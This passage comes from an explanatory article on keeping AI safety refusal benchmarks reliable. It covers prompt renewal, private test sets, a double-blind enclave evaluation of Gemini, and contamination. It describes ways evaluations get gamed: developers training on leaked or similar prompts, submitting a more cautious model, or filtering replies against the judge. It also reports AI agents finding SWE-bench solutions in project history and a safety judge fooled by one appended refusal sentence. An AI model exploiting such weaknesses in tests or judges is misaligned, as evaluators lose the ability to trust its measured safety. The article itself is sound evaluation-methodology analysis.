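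### MLCommons' plan for renewing AILuminate

In April 2026, MLCommons announced a system that uses statistics like these to decide which AILuminate prompts to replace. It plans to retire prompts that no longer separate models, that nearly every system passes, or that largely duplicate other prompts. MLCommons can replace these with prompts it holds in reserve. After each change, it will check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

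MLCommons also wants more kinds of people to write prompts, including volunteers from member organisations and vetted members of the public. This should make the prompts more varied and make good scores depend less on knowing the style of three suppliers. But more people, some of them at companies that build models, would then know a few of the private prompts.

The announcement calls AILuminate's existing prompts "human-authored", which seems too strong. Suppliers had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, and McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately use language models to produce prompts. This matters for a held-out set because machine-written prompts are more likely to resemble the synthetic data that developers use for safety training.

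So far this is mostly a plan. MLCommons said it would build the first parts during 2026 and describe the full method in a later paper. The announcement includes no figures on how many prompts have stopped being useful or how quickly that happened.

### BenchRisk's longevity scores

MLCommons supports its case for renewal by citing BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues' system for rating benchmarks. BenchRisk gives each of 26 benchmarks five ratings, including one for longevity, or how well the benchmark's makers have protected it from becoming unreliable over time.

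The rating gives points for precautions. For example, McGregor and colleagues assign a severity of 0.8 to the problem of developers running a test without limit. They estimate that refusing to run tests on demand makes this problem 70% less likely, so a benchmark with that rule earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points. They add up the points and rescale the total to a score from 0 to 100.

AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and the private version of ARC-AGI scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and the public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. MLCommons gives the median as 5, but the median of the published scores is 5.5.

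These are expert judgements about precautions and don't measure how long the benchmarks' scores stayed accurate. For seven benchmarks, McGregor and colleagues compared longevity with how quickly models caught up with people, but they say the sample was far too small to support conclusions.

MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, which is misleading. Six of its eleven authors, including McGregor, also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. BenchRisk began with a list of problems that MLCommons' working groups had found in an earlier version of their benchmark, and the team extended the list while building AILuminate. AILuminate will naturally do well on a checklist that grew out of its own development.

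McGregor and colleagues mark the benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk and say their process probably favours benchmarks they examined early, although it could also count against those benchmarks in some ways. Such a connection doesn't guarantee a high score. BBQ, a test of social bias that shares an author with BenchRisk, scored 0, and MLCommons' earlier safety benchmark scored 21. AILuminate's score of 75 is good evidence that MLCommons took many more precautions than other benchmark makers, but not that AILuminate's results will stay reliable for longer.

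### Public and private parts of one benchmark

Many evaluators publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest private. Researchers can then inspect the public prompts and try methods on them, while the private ones provide a check on the results. ARC-AGI also has "semi-private" puzzles, which its makers allow on servers they don't control so that they can test commercial models without sending the fully private puzzles to the companies.

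The public and private parts are easiest to compare if the evaluator assigns prompts to them at random, as MLCommons did. Otherwise, the evaluator should at least publish both scores for models that finished training before the release. AgentHarm did this, so anyone who finds a gap between a later Claude model's two scores can compare it with the gap of 12 to 18 points that existed before any exposure.

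If the same people write a benchmark's public and private prompts, the private set can't reveal overfitting to their style. Replacing the private prompts with more of the same kind wouldn't help, so an evaluator occasionally needs new writers or a different way of writing prompts.

### Generating a new test each time

An evaluator can also generate new prompts for each round of testing and discard them afterwards. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) did this for safety and three other areas. For the safety test, a language model wrote harmful requests based on a database of real incidents involving AI. A panel of small models answered them, and the system used the results to steer towards more informative prompts. It then selected a final set for difficulty, variety, novelty and disagreement among a second panel of models.

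Deniz and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of 24 models with the ranking on aiXamine, their earlier benchmark with fixed prompts. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. For safety, *τ* was −0.016, so a model's rank on the fixed prompts did not help predict its rank on the new ones.

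Contamination probably isn't the main reason. Seven of aiXamine's nine safety tests measure refusal, while the other two check replies for harmful language and tended to rank models the opposite way. With the seven refusal tests alone, *τ* rose to 0.670, which means the rankings agreed on about five in six pairs of models. The near-zero figure is therefore misleading as evidence that fixed refusal tests have stopped working.

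A comparison with HELM Safety, an independent benchmark, gave a less clear result. Across the ten models that HELM Safety shares with SSP-Bench, the generated test had a *τ* of 0.600 with HELM Safety's overall safety score and 0.511 with its refusal tests alone. Agreement was slightly lower for the refusal tests, but ten models are too few to conclude much from the difference.

Some individual scores changed dramatically:

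| Model | Fixed safety tests | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have learned to refuse familiar public prompts without learning to refuse similar new ones. But the system chose prompts that were difficult for other models, including several from the Llama family, so lower scores are partly by design. Contamination can't explain why Qwen3.5 did so much better on the generated prompts. A possible explanation is that the fixed scores also include the two tests of harmful language.

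Test sets from three separate runs of the safety generator produced very similar rankings, with an average *τ* of about 0.93 between them. An evaluator could therefore discard a set after each use and get nearly the same ranking from the next one, which makes leaked prompts much less of a problem.

The test generator must also stay private. A developer with a copy could produce unlimited training data from the same source as the test, and training on it would raise the model's scores on every future set. Comparing scores between runs wouldn't reveal this, because every set would be equally affected.

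### What renewal costs

Replacing the prompts makes it harder to tell whether models have improved, because the same model can score differently on the new ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote all the prompts in a 2024 safety benchmark and tested 14 models on both versions with the same judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model refused everything, English scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts.

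Score changes varied widely around the average. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.03 higher on the new prompts, while Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and dropped from fourth place to ninth. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20. A single correction therefore could not convert every model's old score into its new one.

Training on the 2024 prompts might explain part of the largest falls. However, Llama 3 8B's score also fell by 0.09, and Meta released that model before the benchmark appeared. The new prompts also differ in style, and some include claims of backing from an authority, which may work better on some models than on others.

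To prevent invalid comparisons, MLCommons's guidelines allow comparisons only between official results from the same version of the benchmark in the same language. Its grades are also unsuitable for tracking progress, because they are relative to a reference that can change. If the reference's violation rate falls from 2% to 1%, an unchanged system with a rate of 2.5% goes from "Good" to "Fair".

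One compromise is to replace only some of the prompts at a time. Suppose the bookseller has 400 private prompts and replaces 100 with new ones that are 8 points harder. An unchanged chatbot's score then falls by 2 points. The bookseller can avoid this error by comparing chatbots only on the 300 prompts that both have answered, but those are the prompts most likely to have leaked.

Item response theory has the same weakness. To put new prompts on the old scale, an evaluator needs models that have answered both the old prompts and the new ones. If the old prompts have leaked, recent models will seem more cautious than they are, and the new prompts will seem harder than they are. The evaluator would then adjust for difficulty that isn't there and could hide a real decline in safety.

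Changing the judge may disrupt comparisons more than changing the prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that swapping the scoring method changed measured rates of unsafe replies more than swapping the prompt set did, though the sample was small. An evaluator who replaces both at once can't tell which one changed the scores. But a new judge can rescore saved replies from old models, including models that developers have withdrawn, while new prompts require the evaluator to run the old models again.

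## Can a private test be kept secret and still be trusted?

An evaluator who tests a closed model has to send the prompts to the company that made it, and that company could log them. If the prompts stay secret, outsiders can't check their quality and have to trust the evaluator.

### Sending the questions to the company under test

Open-weight models avoid the first problem because an evaluator can download the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run the test privately. For a closed model, the evaluator could ask for a copy of the weights, but these are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

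To keep a private test secret, the developer usually promises, often in a contract, not to log the evaluator's traffic. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such arrangements "have long kept external test prompts confidential". All three work at Google, which receives the prompts, and an evaluator can't check the claim from outside. Trask and colleagues, half of whom also work at Google, accept that prompts could still leak into later training runs by accident.

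Refusal prompts seem especially likely to leak this way. Developers scan traffic for misuse, and those scans should flag a list of harmful requests. Unless the agreement also covers flagged messages, the prompts may reach a safety team looking for training examples.

A developer can also open a separate channel for approved testers. This keeps the prompts out of ordinary logs and limits which employees can see them, but the developer then knows which traffic is a test. The evaluator has to trust that the channel uses the same model and filters that everyone else gets.

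Scale AI, which runs a set of private rankings called SEAL, is stricter. According to Truong and colleagues, it blocks models that may already have been exposed to its prompts through an interface. This protects the rankings but makes it harder to compare successive models from one developer on the same prompts.

An evaluator can statistically test a developer's promise not to log prompts, but only after the fact. Suppose she randomly splits 800 prompts into two halves, sends one half to this year's model, and sends both to next year's. If next year's model refuses 94% of the prompts that this year's model also received and 90% of the others, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors, which is enough to justify investigating. She would probably miss a smaller leak, and by then the developer has received all 800 prompts.

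### How the double-blind pilot worked

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations announced a pilot that replaces some of this trust with hardware. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, tested it on AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, supplied the software that coordinated both tests and describes its role in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

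The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any code for analysing the replies.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. The only privilege this brings is the ability to switch it off.
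3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed record of the software it is running, and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its code and its confidential material.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

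Much of the trust depends on the record in step 3, which shows each party what software the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate showing that the key is genuine. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of its software and signs the results. Each party compares these hashes with the ones it expects and sends nothing if they differ. The signed record must also include a number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old record as a new one.

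This proves which software is running. It also assures both parties that the cloud company can't read their data, provided that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire. It does not prove that the software is harmless. If the developer's code contained an instruction to copy the prompts to another server, the enclave could carry it out.

Both sides could rule that out by reading all of each other's code, but the code that runs a leading model usually contains trade secrets. OpenMined's tools let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers and can't send anything over a network. An evaluator can then approve code without seeing all of it.

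According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators never saw the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the replies in its test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score for the model.

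For refusal tests, the main advantage of an enclave is that prompts could stay secret after being used. An evaluator could send the same 400 prompts to every generation of a model, although the developer would still learn a little from the results each time, particularly if it received a confidential report on which kinds of request its model handled badly.

### What the pilot left to trust

The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose. Gemini depends on Google's own software components, and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all of the code. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services sign and verify the record of what the enclave is running.

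Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud company and part of the verification process. In principle, an enclave protects an evaluator from a dishonest cloud company, but here that company's own model was under test. The pilot probably gives strong protection against accidental leaks, since there is no log from which prompts could end up in a training set. Its protection against deliberate cheating is weaker, although Google would have had to subvert its own security product to read the prompts.

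It's hard to tell how practical the method is. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the cost. They put the extra computing at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which made the graphics processor, not from a measurement in the pilot. Their main complaint is the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The model was also easy to host. Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a family Google had released a year earlier, ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors, and the project's next step is to link them securely. Still, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, then five years old, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

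Even a perfect enclave would not prove that the prompts are any good, since encryption protects a badly written test as well as a careful one. It also would not prove that the tested model is the one people use. The developer uploads the weights, and the procedure does not compare them with those of the public product, so a developer could submit a more cautious version.

An evaluator could partly check this by turning off randomness in word choice, sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public product, and comparing the replies. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because two versions of a model can agree on harmless questions and differ on harmful ones. The public product may also have filters and standing instructions that the enclave version lacks. If so, even an honest test doesn't measure the product people use.

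### The case against private tests

Outsiders often find the mistakes in a public test because they can read it. Because SWE-bench Verified's coding tasks were available to examine, OpenAI could show that many of them were faulty. A private refusal test could have just as many bad items, such as requests that a model ought to answer, but only its makers could notice them.

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes another case, in which some AI agents found the solutions to SWE-bench tasks in the history of the project files they were given. Because the ranking's organisers had published logs of earlier submissions, other people could work out how much this had affected the results. Without those logs, they would have had to rely on the organisers to investigate.

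The judge model may be the worst thing to hide in a refusal test. Feng, Zang and colleagues found that adding one sentence of refusal to a harmful reply could make WildGuard pass it. They could test this because anyone can download WildGuard. Nobody outside MLCommons can freely run the same experiment on AILuminate's official judge.

Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini raise a second objection in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), where they criticise private tests run by companies that also sell training data. Scale AI, for example, sells annotated data to AI developers and ranks their models with SEAL. Truong and colleagues, who draw on that critique, point out that the training data a client buys may follow the same patterns as the test. The company's annotators may also apply the same preferences when they write the data and when they grade the models.

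A private test's scores can be skewed even if nobody leaks a prompt. Suppose a company writes the spoiler test for booksellers' chatbots and also sells spoiler requests as training data. If one bookseller trains its chatbot on nine hundred of those requests and a competitor writes its own, only the first chatbot gets practice with the test's style. It will probably score higher even if both chatbots are equally discreet with real customers.

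The best-known dispute over a private test concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished math problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, and Epoch disclosed only afterward that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch later said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

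There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But many readers had assumed the score came from problems OpenAI had never seen, when "unpublished" meant only that its competitors hadn't seen them. A spoken promise is even harder for outsiders to assess than a written contract.

Secrecy doesn't prevent selective reporting either. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes on fresh questions, so developers can't prepare for particular prompts. Meta nevertheless tested 27 private versions of a model there before releasing Llama 4, and published only the strongest result. A developer could do the same with a private refusal test unless the evaluator limits attempts or publishes every result.

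Nobody else can reproduce a private test's results, which seems to be the hardest objection to answer. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) accept that a trusted third party can prevent leaks, but argue that this makes independent checking harder. If two private tests give conflicting results for a model, readers cannot find out why.

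### What a curator can publish

A curator can answer some of these objections without releasing the whole test. CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. If that isn't possible, it recommends publishing how the evaluator configured the test and reviewed the results. CAISI drew this advice from coding and cybersecurity tests, but it doesn't depend on the subject.

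Outsiders can learn a lot about the labels in a private set from a fairly small sample. If they read 100 prompts drawn at random and find no bad labels, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the labels in the whole set are bad. If they find 8, the best estimate is 8%, give or take about 5 points. If the sample were published with the models' replies and the judge's verdicts, they could also estimate how often the judge is wrong.

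The sample has to be random, though, and a curator with something to hide would prefer to choose it. One remedy is for the curator to publish a fingerprint of every prompt first, then let someone else pick the sample at random. The curator then reveals the sampled prompts, and anyone can check that they match the fingerprints. These prompts are no longer private, so the curator has to replace them or leave them out of the score.

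An independent auditor could also read the whole set in confidence. No prompts would have to be published, but readers would have to trust the auditor. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, although it accepts credits for using models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. The second idea would also suit makers of private tests, since a curator who picks its own auditor has the same conflict of interest as a developer who does.

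*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should publish enough for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. The post is part of a series by a network of AI institutes that includes Singapore's. The double-blind pilot wouldn't meet that standard as a safety evaluation, because its makers published neither a score nor the number of prompts. It did better as a demonstration of the method, since they documented the procedure and its weak points in some detail.

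### Secret questions and an open design

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. They argue that the choice between public and private is badly framed, because evaluators can treat these two parts differently. The content is the prompts, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

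They take the SAT, the American university admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. They then compare four AI evaluations by what each publishes and what it keeps secret. HELM, from Stanford, publishes nearly everything, which makes it easy to check but also easy to train on. SEAL hides its questions and much of its design. Chatbot Arena publishes its methods and gets new questions from users. The US government's face recognition tests combine secret data with published protocols and detailed results.

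The case for hiding a test's content rests partly on economic theory. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an evaluator who hides how much each measure counts can get workers to spread their effort instead of concentrating on whatever pays best. A refusal test could do this by hiding the weights of its hazard categories, so that a developer couldn't raise its score with little effort by working on the easiest one. The result holds only under certain conditions, including that workers dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about their own strengths.

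Truong and colleagues make a sensible case for the split, drawing on existing theory, the case studies and some examples from other people's work, such as GPT-4 solving ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. They don't measure whether private tests give more accurate scores or show how much the split improves honesty.

The split between content and design is also unclear on scoring, which is where it matters most for refusal tests. They count the rule for scoring replies as content, which a curator should hide, but elsewhere list scoring criteria as part of the design, which a curator should publish. This makes little difference in a multiple-choice test, but in a refusal test the judge model determines what counts as harmful. A developer with access to the judge can filter replies against it, while a reader without access can't tell whether its verdicts make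 sense. A reasonable compromise is to keep the judge private but publish its written criteria and its error rates, measured against human readers.

The SAT is also a demanding comparison because the College Board can check SAT scores against students' university grades. The maker of a refusal test would need to show that its scores predict how often a model helps real users do harm, and only developers have access to most of the conversations needed to check this.

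### Protecting prompts that stay public

Many refusal tests will stay public, if only because researchers need prompts they can inspect and share. Developers can make scores on these tests more useful by reporting overlap, the share of test prompts that also appear in the training data. Developers have long done this for tests of knowledge. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and that Llama 2's developers found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU.

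The percentage is more useful with separate scores for the prompts that matched and those that didn't. Suppose 120 of 400 test prompts match the training data, and the model refuses 98% of those and 88% of the other 280. The overall score is 91%, but 88% is the better guide to unseen requests. It is still imperfect because widely copied prompts may also be blunter and easier to refuse, and a search for matching strings will have missed some paraphrases among the 280.

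A canary string is a marker, usually a long random identifier, that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. The string is also a crude check for leaks, since a model that can complete it has probably trained on text that included it.

Canary strings work only if developers choose to filter out text that contains them, and if copies of the test keep the string. Someone who pastes a single prompt into a paper or a chat usually copies it without the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has a canary string in its files, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data, and left it out of the published results. With refusal tests, a team may also want the harmful prompts for training. That team can use the canary string to identify the prompts, and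 the string doesn't prevent anyone from training on them.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose making the data itself unusable for training. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token. To write a reply, the model needs only these stored lists and one more list for the last token, which comes from the layer before the final one. It doesn't need the words. Training normally does start from the words, so a benchmark's makers could publish the stored numbers in their place:

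published item = (keys and values from every layer, final-token state, expected answer)

Only the model that produced these numbers can use them directly. The makers would therefore compute them with one widely used "anchor" model, and other developers would translate them into a form their own models could use. This might work, since studies show that different models represent text in similar ways, but the translation would only be approximate. That is a serious drawback for refusals, because a small error could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

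The format also seems easy to reverse. In most current models, the value that the first layer computes for a token depends only on that token:

value = *W* × normalised embedding of the token

Here *W* is a fixed table of weights. Anyone with the anchor model could compute this value for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 in all, and recover the prompt by looking up the published values one at a time. Keeping the anchor model secret would prevent that, but developers need it for the translation. The proposal requires that recovering the text be impractical, so the format would have to change before a benchmark could rely on it.

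Even a working version would face the main objection to private tests, which is that nobody could read the prompts to check whether they were fair. The proposal does include a plain-text sample, which developers need for the translation, so readers could at least check that part.

*Benchmark Contamination* examines, from the reader's perspective, which threats remain after a developer takes a given precaution. It distinguishes five types of contamination by what reaches the model. The table applies them to the bookseller's spoiler test.

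| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A test item, in any wording | The test prompts appear in the training data | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The material behind an item | The test adapts tricks from a web forum that the model has read | Check where items came from |
| Temporal | An outcome that was unknown when the item was written | Hardly applies, since the right response is always to refuse | Ask about things still unresolved |
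| Distributional | The pattern that items follow | The model trained on nine hundred requests from the same generator | Compare scores on original and altered items |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | A chatbot with web search finds the test and its scoring rules | Isolate the model and read its transcripts |

A private test set blocks only the first of these routes. This matches the other evidence on refusals, where training on data from the same source as the test can raise a score without any leak. One proposed remedy for distributional contamination is to make new items with a published generator, but this could worsen the problem if developers train on the generator's output.

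The paper turns the five types into a form that an evaluator fills in for each score. The form covers the kinds of case tested, the effort spent drawing out the model's abilities, the controls against contamination, and whether the items have been regenerated. Evaluators may answer "unknown", which is sensible because that is often the true answer for a closed model.

Two people from outside the project applied the scheme to 41 published documents, including 20 evaluation papers. No document addressed all five types of contamination. The two people often disagreed, mostly about whether a question applied to a document. Their median agreement score on individual questions was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The form would need clearer rules before readers could compare different evaluators' answers.
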